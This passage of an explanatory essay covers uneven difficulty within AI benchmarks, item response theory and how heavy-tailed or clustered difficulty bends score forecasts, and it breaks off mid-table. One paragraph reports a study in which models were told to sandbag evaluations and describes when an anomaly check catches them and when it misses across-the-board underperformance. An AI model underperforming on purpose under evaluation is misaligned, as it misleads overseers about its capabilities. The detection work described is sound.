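# Uneven difficulty within AI benchmarks and what it does to forecasts of AI progress

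## What does a benchmark score say, and what does it leave out?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare them. Each question or task is called an item, and the score is the share of items a model gets right. According to NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, evaluators often report this single figure for a whole benchmark.

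Benchmarks usually give full credit or none for each answer. FrontierMath is a set of 338 mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model earns one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong or missing one. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours and the hardest would take several days, but each is worth one point.

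Most benchmarks follow a similar pattern. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) describes the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from genetics to international law. When it came out in 2020, the best language model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which AI companies stopped reporting their scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. MMLU had become saturated, meaning the best models scored so high that the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them.

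Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Their index measures how close the top five scores are relative to statistical noise, so it can also be high when every model is stuck at a low score. They call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to tell apart from saturation in practice. Scores on the 29 benchmarks therefore no longer separate the leading models, but some of these benchmarks may be far from solved.

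Forecasters also use benchmark scores to predict progress, by plotting each model's score against its release date and extending the trend. The appendix to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes a standard method, which keeps only the models that were plausibly the best when they appeared, rescales the scores so that random guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and fits an S-shaped curve through the points. The method is appealing because scores have a maximum of 100%, and the fitted curve gives a date for getting close to it. Public forecasts also extrapolate other kinds of trends. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* extrapolates to a general-purpose "digital worker" by the early 2030s.

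Extrapolating a benchmark score to 100% assumes, although the chart doesn't show it, that the unsolved items will be about as hard for the next few models as the most recently solved items were for current models.

### Two tests, one score

Suppose a model scores 80 on each of two 100-item tests. It solves the same 80 items on both, ranging from school exercises to hard competition problems. On the smooth test, the 20 items it fails are competition problems slightly harder than the ones it solved. On the gapped test, the 20 it fails are research problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

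Suppose also that earlier models scored 40 and then 60 on both tests, at an interval of six months. Their scores matched because every item they solved was among the shared 80. A forecaster who extends the line expects a score of 100 in another six months. That is a fair guess for the smooth test but could be wrong by years for the gapped test, and the forecaster could not tell this from the past scores, which are identical on both tests.

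The tests differ in how much more a model must improve, or how much longer it will take, before it solves the items it now fails. The gapped test can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding progress. Models may improve a great deal between solving hard competition problems and solving the easiest research problem, but the score will stay at 80 the whole time, so someone who watches only the score will conclude that progress has stopped.

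Test designers trade precision against range whenever they choose questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test measures small differences precisely, but only among models near that level. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers many levels but has few questions at each, so the measurements are noisy.

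The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, was a real case close to the gapped test. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale that goes up to 50. The hardest problem the models solved was rated 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. Their scores were enough for a gold medal but placed their ability only somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", because no problem was rated between 25 and 50.

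Similar scores can reflect different patterns of failure, even when no item is especially hard. NIST examined two groups of items, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on any given item, and difficulty varied more between items. On the logic questions, they were more erratic, getting the same item right on one run and wrong on the next. A model that fails erratically needs to become more consistent, whereas one that consistently fails particular items may lack an ability those items require.

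### What a rising score can mean

Models answer with some randomness, so evaluators distinguish pass@1, the ordinary score from a single attempt at each item, from pass@N, the share of items a model solves at least once in N attempts. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passes 69% of tasks on one attempt, 87% at least once in eight attempts, and only 44% on all eight. The last two figures are further apart in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), where Kimi K3 solves 94% of 507 business tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 18% every time.

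So a score can rise a lot just because a model becomes more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models extra tooling for engineering simulations, and most of the gains came from steadier performance on tasks the models had already solved at least once. The study used only 17 tasks, so this result is suggestive at best.

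Solving a problem that no model has solved before is stronger evidence that the frontier has moved than solving one that some model has already solved. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* counts the two separately for the benchmark's hardest section. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, which raised the record from 19% to 31%. Models had already solved 11 of those 15 in earlier runs, and no model had solved the other four. The record therefore rose by 12 percentage points, while the share of problems ever solved by any model rose by about 8.

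Scores can also change when the model stays the same. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) mentions that GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% after the evaluators allowed it ten times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5 had hit the old limit on only 3% of problems, so the higher limit probably accounts for at most three points of the gain, and luck between runs may account for the rest. The test can change too. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI released a version of FrontierMath in June 2026 that addressed those errors, and that scores rose across the board. A chart that combined scores from the two versions would show a jump that didn't come from better models.

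Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts, gives a partial preview of future scores, because a model's successor may routinely solve problems that the model solved only once. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times in October 2025. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% to 46%, and each doubling of the attempts added less than the one before. Epoch then made 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded. Pooling every run of every model that Epoch had on file brought the total to 57%. Newer models have surpassed these figures, but the results still matter for forecasting because they show that pass@N can identify which problems are within reach but gives very little information about how far away the others are.

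### Hard for people, hard for models

The label "research problem" in the two-test example describes what people find difficult, which can differ from what models find difficult. NIST estimated the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, from the answers of 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. People and models may struggle with different questions, or the writers may have misjudged their own questions, and the data are not enough to tell which.

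At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, how hard a problem was for people did not always match how hard it was for models. Problem 1 was the easiest of the six for people, since one observation about a triangle is enough to solve it. Epoch AI reports that no publicly available model solved it in independent testing, and that the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra. Problem 3 had the highest difficulty rating of the five that the models solved, but the obvious approach worked.

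Models also still fail some questions that seem easy. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question from a set of grade-school word problems, though the question contains a trick that people fall for too. A forecaster who wants to know how soon models will solve the last 20 items should therefore be wary of difficulty labels assigned by people. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, instead estimates difficulty from solvers' right and wrong answers.

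### The claim and its rivals

The claim at issue is that benchmarks tend to have a heavy tail of hard items, meaning that very hard items are much more common than a bell curve of difficulty would allow, and that this makes a score a poor guide to how far a model is from solving the rest. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* makes an early version of this claim. It reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 28% on the supposedly hardest tier of FrontierMath, barely below its average for the whole set, and suggests that the problems the model solved may have needed few ideas. If so, anyone who could not see the problems would find a later jump to 60% very hard to interpret.

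At least three other accounts could explain the items that models still fail. One is that the tail may be short, meaning that the remaining items are only a little harder than the solved ones, as on the smooth test. In that case, extending the line works fairly well.

Or the items may be faulty, with wrong answer keys or unclear wording, as are those behind MMLU's last few points. A flat score near the top would then reflect a noise ceiling, the highest score a correct solver can get, and models could have almost nothing left to gain on the sound items.

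The last possibility is that many hard items look remote because they all depend on one missing skill or tool, and they become solvable at about the same time when a new method supplies it. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a stagnated benchmark can start to distinguish between models again after a shift such as the arrival of reasoning models or tool use. A modest example came in 2025, when ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved. Epoch AI attributed this to web search, which no other model in the comparison had.

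Fourteen problems are about 5% of the set, too few to count as a collapse of the tail. But a toy calculation in the same piece gives a simple reason to expect larger changes. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, the model needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it once, so the problem looks impossible in any normal evaluation. If the next model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem on about one attempt in three. Real problems don't divide so neatly, but an item can still look hopeless until a moderate improvement brings it within range.

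These accounts predict different paths for the score. With a short tail, the score keeps climbing at roughly its old pace. With a heavy tail, it should slow down, as models solve the remaining items one at a time and at long intervals. Faulty items keep the score flat until somebody repairs the test. If the hard items all require a skill that models lack, the score may stay flat for a long time and then jump. More than one account can apply to the same benchmark, because it can contain broken items, merely awkward ones and truly hard ones.

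### Why it matters for dangerous capabilities

Akhtar and colleagues note that benchmarks guide decisions about deploying models and inform policy and regulation. Some of these benchmarks test for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers and governments have named capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. Because safeguards take time to build, they would like to know how soon models will reach those thresholds.

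When a benchmark is used to decide when precautions are needed, a score of 80% does not show how close the model is to solving the remaining 20% of problems. If those problems are just out of reach, the next release may cross the threshold for precautions. If they are far out of reach, the score could stay the same for years, and expensive precautions taken now would be premature. Preparing too late and preparing too early do not cause equal harm. The forecaster in the worst position may be one who has learned from several slow benchmarks to expect the last problems to take a long time, and then meets a benchmark where models solve them all at once.

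A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that on many hard tasks the success rate can climb rapidly towards 100% as attempts accumulate, which makes risk under repeated attempts a problem for companies and regulators. An attacker who can retry without consequence needs only one success, so pass@N is the better measure of that risk. If a failed attempt alerts the defender, pass@1 is better. For a model like Kimi K3, which solves nearly all of the business tasks on some attempts but few of them on every attempt, the choice of measure could determine whether it crosses a threshold.

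## How can the difficulty of questions and the ability of models be measured on one scale?

Item response theory (IRT) places test-takers and questions on one scale. A test-taker's position is its ability, a question's position is its difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the distance between the two. Psychologists developed the theory for human exams, and AI researchers now apply it to language models. Forecasters can use it to estimate how far beyond a model's ability each unsolved question is, which they can't learn from a benchmark score. IRT can provide this estimate if at least a few models solve the question, but it provides much less information about questions that no model solves.

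### The formulas

The simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford text on evaluation, give it in a form equivalent to this:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the chance that the solver gets the item right, θ (theta) is the solver's ability, b is the item's difficulty and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the difference θ − b. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. A solver whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one whose ability is four units below it succeeds less than 2% of the time.

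The Rasch model assumes that success becomes more likely at the same rate on every item. The two-parameter formula drops that assumption by adding a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The larger a is, the more sharply the chance of success rises with ability near the item's difficulty. For a solver whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, P is 88% if a = 2 and 62% if a = 0.5.

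On multiple-choice tests even a very weak solver sometimes guesses right, so the three-parameter formula adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four answer options, c is about 0.25. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty b then succeeds 62.5% of the time, so b is no longer the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of success.

Researchers disagree about how many parameters are needed to model results on AI benchmarks. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an early effort, assigned numerical difficulties to the problems in six datasets. It based three datasets' difficulties on human results in mathematics contests, programming contests and chess puzzles, and the rest on the answers of thousands of language models from a public leaderboard. Where the paper used IRT, the Rasch model fitted best, with or without a guessing term.

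Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) preferred a two-parameter model in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, counting a safe response as a right answer. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold between items within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. However, a stricter criterion, which penalises each extra parameter more heavily, favoured the Rasch model on seven of the eight, so the case for two parameters is less clear. Adding a guessing term helped on only one benchmark, which is unsurprising because the models answered in free text.

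### A test with three items

Take a test with three items at difficulties 0, 2 and 5, all with a = 1, and two models at abilities 2 and 3. The two-parameter formula gives these chances of success:

| Item difficulty | Model at ability 2 | Model at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% |
| 5 | 5% | 12% |
| Expected score | 48% | 60% |

One unit of ability raises the expected score by 12 percentage points. About 60% of that gain comes from the middle item, and the hardest item contributes no more than the easiest. The stronger model needs two more units of ability to have a 50% chance of answering the hardest item correctly, and a model with that much ability would have an expected score of about 82%.

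### Estimating both at once

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance. Evaluators start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell holds 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A model's ordinary score is the average of its row, but IRT needs the whole table. This is one reason *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls item-level data essential to a science of AI evaluation.

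Truong and Koyejo use the example of 100 models and 1,000 questions, which makes 100,000 answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) counts N + 2M unknowns in the two-parameter formula: an ability for each of N models, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each of M questions. The example therefore has 2,100 unknowns.

Software then looks for the values that make the observed table most probable. A simple version starts with a rough difficulty for each item, perhaps based on the share of models that fail it. It uses those difficulties to find the ability that best fits each model's row, then uses the abilities to revise each item's difficulty and discrimination to fit its column better. It repeats both steps until the values settle. Real programs are more refined. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimate the items while averaging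 over a bell curve of possible abilities, then hold the items fixed and estimate each model's ability.

Under the Rasch model, the most probable ability for a row is the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. A model that solves any two of the three items above gets an ability of about 3.6. Truong and Koyejo prove that the total number of right answers then contains all the information about ability in the row. So ranking models by score is sound if all items discriminate equally. If they don't, the items that discriminate better should count for more.

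The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves predictions unchanged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which ties the unit to the particular models in the study. *Models*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, compares an ability scale to degrees Celsius, because differences on it are meaningful but ratios such as "twice as able" are not. An ability of 3 in one study may be quite different from an ability of 3 in another, unless the studies share items or models that link their scales. The scale also doesn't measure time, so a forecaster who knows that an item is two units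 above a model's ability still has to find out how fast models gain a unit.

### How much one answer reveals

Some questions are more useful than others for estimating a model's ability. Statisticians measure this usefulness with Fisher information, which for the two-parameter formula is a²P(1 − P). It is largest when P is one half, which happens when the question's difficulty matches the model's ability.

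With a = 1, a matched item carries 0.25 units of information. An item four units above the model carries 0.018, about one fourteenth as much, because the model was almost certain to fail and we learn little from its failure. Precision improves with the square root of total information, so one hundred matched items locate a model with a standard error of 0.2 units, while one hundred items that are four units too hard leave an error of about 0.75. The loss is worse when discrimination is high. At a = 2, an item four units too hard carries about one 750th of the information of a matched one.

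By the same formula, testing a model on an item far above its ability gives almost no information about how hard the item is. Raising the difficulty of the third item in the example from 5 to 8 would lower the two models' expected scores only from 48% and 60% to 46% and 56%. On a real test, luck could easily produce differences that small.

### Tests that adapt to the model

In adaptive testing, a program re-estimates the model's ability after each answer, then picks the unused question that gives the most information at that estimate. Weak models therefore get easy questions and strong models get hard ones.

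In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive testing at Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. They fitted the two-parameter formula separately to six benchmarks, using the results of 102 models, and then tested six other models at dozens of points during their training. They checked how well the result on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another that measures a similar skill. With ten items, the adaptive test's predictions were off by 10 places on average, compared with 20 for the plain score on ten random items. On MMLU, the adaptive method gave better predictions and steadier results with one-fiftieth as many items.

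Adaptive testing also avoided most faulty questions, because a wrong answer key tends to lower a question's discrimination. Random samples of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in adaptive tests of the same length.

They also found that on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, one model's score on 500 random items stopped rising over the last 30% of its training, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. Part of the apparent saturation therefore came from how the items were chosen and weighted. However, the gains were within the range that the fitted items covered, and the models were small compared with those of the leading companies.

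For the safety benchmarks, adaptive testing mainly reduced cost. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that about ten adaptively chosen items recover the results of several individual benchmarks at 97–99% lower cost, with 18–34% less error than ten random items. This advantage in accuracy shrinks as tests get longer. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

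A fitted scale also predicts which items a model of a given ability is likely to pass, so evaluators can check for unusual patterns of answers. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones looks odd even if its total score is ordinary. Researchers tested this check by instructing models to change their behaviour under evaluation, a form of sandbagging. When the instruction affected only some items, the check flagged 90–97% of the runs, but it also flagged 10% of honest models. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model changed its answers across the board, because such a model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught most of those runs.

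### Items that no model solves

If the earlier models at abilities 2 and 3 both fail a new item, the data give only a lower bound on its difficulty. The chance of two failures would be 13% at difficulty 2, 84% at 5 and 99% at 8, and it keeps rising towards 100% as the difficulty grows, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Below a difficulty of about 1.3, the chance of two failures would be less than 5%, so the item is probably harder than that.

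More failed attempts raise the lower bound on an item's difficulty. Epoch AI, for example, has reported a hundred failed attempts at each of ten FrontierMath problems. If the model at ability 3 failed an item a hundred times, and the attempts were independent, the same 5% rule would put the difficulty above 6.5. That figure assumes a discrimination of a = 1. The bound drops to about 4.7 with a = 2 and rises to about 10 with a = 0.5. Nobody can estimate the discrimination of an item that has no successes, so even the lower bound depends partly on an assumption.

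Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every item on which all models gave the same result, because such items could not distinguish between the models. Removing these and the unanswered items reduced the set from 5,255 items to 5,067. This is reasonable for comparing existing models, but anyone using the remaining items to study the spread of difficulty would miss the easiest and hardest ones.

Hofmann and colleagues kept the unsolved items, which all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. They point out that a new model better than all the earlier ones will quickly reach these items, and that the fitted scale does not show which of them are harder. Their remedy is to refit the scale regularly as new models appear.

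The finite difficulty that such a fit gives an unsolved item comes from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing any answers. A bell-shaped prior keeps unsolved items fairly close to the rest, while a heavy-tailed prior lets them lie much further out. The answers give little reason to prefer one prior over the other. A chart of fitted difficulties therefore cannot show whether a benchmark has a heavy tail, because its shape beyond the strongest model depends mostly on the choice of prior.

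### Hard, or impossible to get right?

An extra parameter can make hard items disappear from the difficulty scale. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a four-parameter formula in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, an AAAI conference paper. The fourth parameter, feasibility, is the highest chance of success that an extremely able model can reach on an item. They trained two small neural networks on the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. One network estimates the models' abilities, and the other estimates the four parameters of each item.

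They found that question difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. They conclude that even the hardest questions were far below the top models' level, which, if true, would mean the benchmarks have no hard tail.

The same fit, however, gives GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, two sets of science questions, the lowest average feasibility of the 11 benchmarks. When strong models fail an item, either high difficulty or low feasibility can account for it in the formula, and 12 answers per item provide little evidence for telling them apart. Zhou and colleagues read low feasibility as a sign of vague or badly posed questions, but some of those questions may have been too hard for models of that generation. Determining whether a question is flawed or just hard requires someone to read it or a later model to solve it.

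Their method chose items well. Ranking the stronger models on the 1,000 most informative items gave almost the same order as human preferences, with an agreement of 0.90 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Ranking them on all 41,871 items gave an agreement of only 0.24. The comparison covered at most eight models, though, so a few swapped places would change the agreement a good deal.

### More than one ability

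*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) names three assumptions behind the two-parameter formula: the chance of success rises with ability, a single ability accounts for the answers, and, once that ability is known, success on one item does not help predict success on another. The second assumption is the most obvious one to criticize, because a model may be strong in mathematics and weak in coding, and then no single ordering of models holds for every item.

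AI evaluators can check more directly than school examiners whether a single scale fits. *Models* explains that a person typically answers each exam question once, so nobody observes that person's chance of success. A language model can answer the same question many times. If repeated runs show that one model beats another on some questions and clearly loses on others, a single scale is wrong for that pair.

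The evidence suggests that a mixed collection of tests measures more than one ability. For the eight safety benchmarks, a single factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret the three as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones, so averaging the two scores would hide both tendencies.

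The usual reply is to give each model several abilities. With two, the formula becomes:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the weights of those abilities on the item, and d is higher for easier items. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies this approach to the answers of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without any labels for what each benchmark was meant to measure, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as general reasoning and safety. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore partly reflect trouble following the question.

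BenchMIRT also predicted whether a model would get a question right when that model's answer was hidden. It was correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on the model's overall benchmark score. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models on randomly held-out questions. Ai2 notes that all 100 models came out by March 2025 and that a different mix of benchmarks might produce different dimensions.

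Extra dimensions do not always help. Hofmann and colleagues tried two to five abilities within each benchmark and saw no consistent improvement. But using a single ability across all six benchmarks gave a plainly wrong result for one model, whose estimated ability rose during training while it became less truthful. One ability per benchmark was the best compromise for their data.

Whether ability has one dimension or several matters more for the hardest items than these averages suggest. In the two-ability formula, enough strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. But when an item depends on a tool the model lacks, such as web search, strength elsewhere doesn't make up for it. On a single scale, such items look extremely difficult until the model gets the tool.

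### Related models and small samples

The third assumption, that items are independent once ability is known, fails when items share something besides the ability being measured. For example, two items may rely on the same fact or trick, so a model that gets one right tends to get the other right too. The items then provide less evidence than their number implies, and the estimates look more precise than they are. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* emphasizes that the assumption is unrelated to whether a model remembers earlier questions.

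The models tested are not independent either. Developers often build new models by fine-tuning, merging or distilling existing ones, and a group of near-copies can skew the estimates of question difficulty towards that group's particular strengths and weaknesses. Hofmann and colleagues excluded such derivatives for that reason.

Related models are not quite duplicates, however. In the safety study, 41 pairs of models had abilities too close for a 40-item test to separate, and in 24 of those pairs both models came from the same vendor. The median pair still disagreed on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the set. Some of that disagreement is noise, since models changed their answers when retested, on 3% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another.

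AI studies have few test-takers, and removing related models leaves even fewer. Human testing programmes can often draw on thousands of people for a modest number of questions, whereas AI benchmarks have many questions and few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect of this shortage by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 items that appeared best at separating stronger models from weaker ones in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Priors that discouraged extreme values raised those figures to 68% and 76%, but about a quarter to a third of the apparent discrimination still came from the particular models in the sample.

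Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem using simulated data, where the true values are known. They compared four estimation tools, including a neural method of the type that Zhou and colleagues use, across 18,000 conditions based on six popular benchmarks. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster tools could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were clustered or skewed. Zhou and colleagues had reported that their estimates stayed fairly stable when they refitted on random subsets of items. This suggests that the estimates don't depend heavily on the choice of items, but it doesn't address the objection, because they used the same 12 models every time.

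*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that IRT's fitted values depend on the population of test-takers and cannot predict performance on items that were not part of the fit, which limits their use in forecasting. This limit also applies to BenchMIRT's 79%, because other models had already answered the questions it predicted. Researchers have still extended IRT to whole benchmarks, to the software tasks of the evaluation group METR, and to biology tests studied at RAND, a research institute.

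Sample size is most misleading at the hard end of a benchmark. A study may include nearly two hundred models, but only a few may have abilities near the difficulty of the hardest items. By the information formula, with a = 1, a hundred models with abilities four units below an item's difficulty provide about as much information about that difficulty as seven models with abilities equal to it.

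## How does the spread of difficulty bend the curve of scores over time?

A model's expected score on a test is its chance of solving an item, averaged over all the items. The average depends on the model's ability and on how many items lie at each level of difficulty. As a formula:

S(θ) = ∫ P(θ, b) f(b) db

Here S is the expected score, θ is ability, and P(θ, b) is the chance, given by one of the IRT formulas, of solving an item of difficulty b. The density f(b) is the share of the test's items per unit of difficulty near b. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) also treats benchmarks as distributions over difficulty in which every question has equal weight.

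The formula becomes simpler if every item flips from failed to solved at the moment when ability passes its difficulty. P is then 1 for items below the model's ability and 0 for items above it, so the score is the share of items below the model's ability:

S(θ) = F(θ)

F is the cumulative distribution of difficulty. Its slope is the density f(θ), so a small gain in ability raises the score by the share of items in the stretch that the model has just crossed. If ability grows over time, the score rises at this rate:

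dS/dt = f(θ) × dθ/dt

How fast a model's score rises depends on the density of items at the model's current level and on how fast the model improves. Items far above or below that level don't affect the rate. Spreading the items out lowers the density at each level and makes the curve less steep, so the test is worse at separating solvers of similar ability. *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* (Lord, 1952) found this for human exams.

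### A bell curve and a heavy tail

Suppose ability rises by one unit a year and a model scores 50% today. If difficulty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, the score reaches 75% in 0.67 years, 90% in 1.28 years and 99% in 2.33 years. The score takes eight months to rise from 50% to 75% but more than a year to rise from 90% to 99%.

For the heavy-tailed test, take a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has far more extreme values. Its cumulative distribution is simple enough to check by hand:

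F(x) = 1/2 + x / (2√(2 + x²))

Setting x to the number of years divided by 0.826 makes this test agree with the first one at 75%. The two then separate:

| Score | Years needed, bell curve | Years needed, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.41 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 5.75 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 18.4 |

Between 25% and 75%, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point. A score near 50% on a test of 500 items has a standard error of about two points, so nobody could use scores in that range to tell the tests apart. The curves differ more at the bottom, where a model from 2.33 years ago would have scored 1% on the bell-curve test and 5% on the heavy-tailed one. But that difference comes from very easy items, and a real benchmark can have few of those even if it has many very hard ones.

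Scores slow down near the top whether difficulty follows a bell curve or has a heavy tail, so a slowdown by itself is weak evidence of a heavy tail. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that benchmark data increasingly confirm a common pattern, in which most capable models soon solve a large share of the items while a small hard tail stays unsolved for long periods. A plain bell curve produces much the same pattern. In the example above, the score climbs from 16% to 84% in two years and then takes another two to reach 99.9%. A heavy tail differs only in how much longer the last stretch takes. Cutting failures from 1% to 0.25% takes another half a unit of ability on the bell-curve test and nearly six units on the heavy-tailed test.

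Repeated attempts have a similar effect, which can be calculated exactly. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. The average of this chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly, even though it shrinks exponentially for each problem. For example, if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected share of unsolved problems after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts. If p is one half for every problem, the expected share after ten attempts is about 0.1%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are rare, follows a power law in k if and only if the distribution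 of p across problems has a particular shape near p = 0.

The examples so far assume that a model fails every item above its ability and passes every item below it. Real models sometimes pass and sometimes fail items near the limit of their ability, and this also slows the rise in scores. If every item on the bell-curve test has a discrimination of 1, going from 50% to 75% takes about 1.3 years, from 50% to 90% takes 2.6, and from 50% to 99% takes 5.1. The last figure is close to the 5.75 years of the heavy-tailed test, but this inconsistency slows the whole climb, while a heavy tail delays the end and has little effect on the early climb.

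### Plateaus and jumps

Difficulty can also come in clusters, which can make the score stall while ability rises steadily. Imagine a test on which 80% of the items lie around the model's present ability and the other 20% lie around five units above it, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. If ability again rises by one unit a year, the score goes from 40% today to 78% after one year and 80% after two. It is still only 80.5% after four years, then climbs to 90% after five and 99.5% after six.

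*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* calls such an empty stretch a coverage gap and proposes detecting it by the largest distance between neighbouring items on the difficulty scale. This works when models already solve items on both sides of the gap, but it is less useful to a forecaster at year three, because nobody can locate the upper cluster until a model solves some of its items.

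*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives the same staircase for models of growing size. In one example, a task draws on skills at three levels, with 40% of the weight on the low level, 40% on the middle and 20% near the top. Accuracy jumps as models reach each level and stays flat in between. The paper therefore treats a plateau as a sign that another jump may be coming. That is possible, but faulty items can also cause a plateau, and in that case no jump follows.

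Scores can also plateau without a gap in difficulty. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions of several datasets by difficulty and tracked each group separately as models grew. Performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The early changes roughly cancelled in the average, so the overall score stagnated, then improved sharply once both groups were rising. The simple derivation can't produce this pattern because it assumes that more ability never lowers the chance of success.

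On a narrow, hard test, the items are similar in difficulty and all well beyond the model. Suppose their average difficulty is three units above the model's present ability, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the model gains one unit a year. The score stays at zero for two years, then reaches 2% after two and a half, 50% after three and 98% after three and a half. Someone who checked the test once a year would see 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% and 100%, and might reasonably suspect a breakthrough in the third year, even though the model improved no faster that year than in any other.

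### What extrapolation predicts

Forecasters commonly extend scores into the future with a straight line or an S-shaped logistic curve, each of which needs at least two scores. The next table compares the dates that both methods predict from the same two early scores on each test with the true dates. Dates are in years from today, with the date for 90% first and the date for 99% second.

| Test | Scores used | Straight line | Logistic curve | True dates |
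|---|---|---|---|---|
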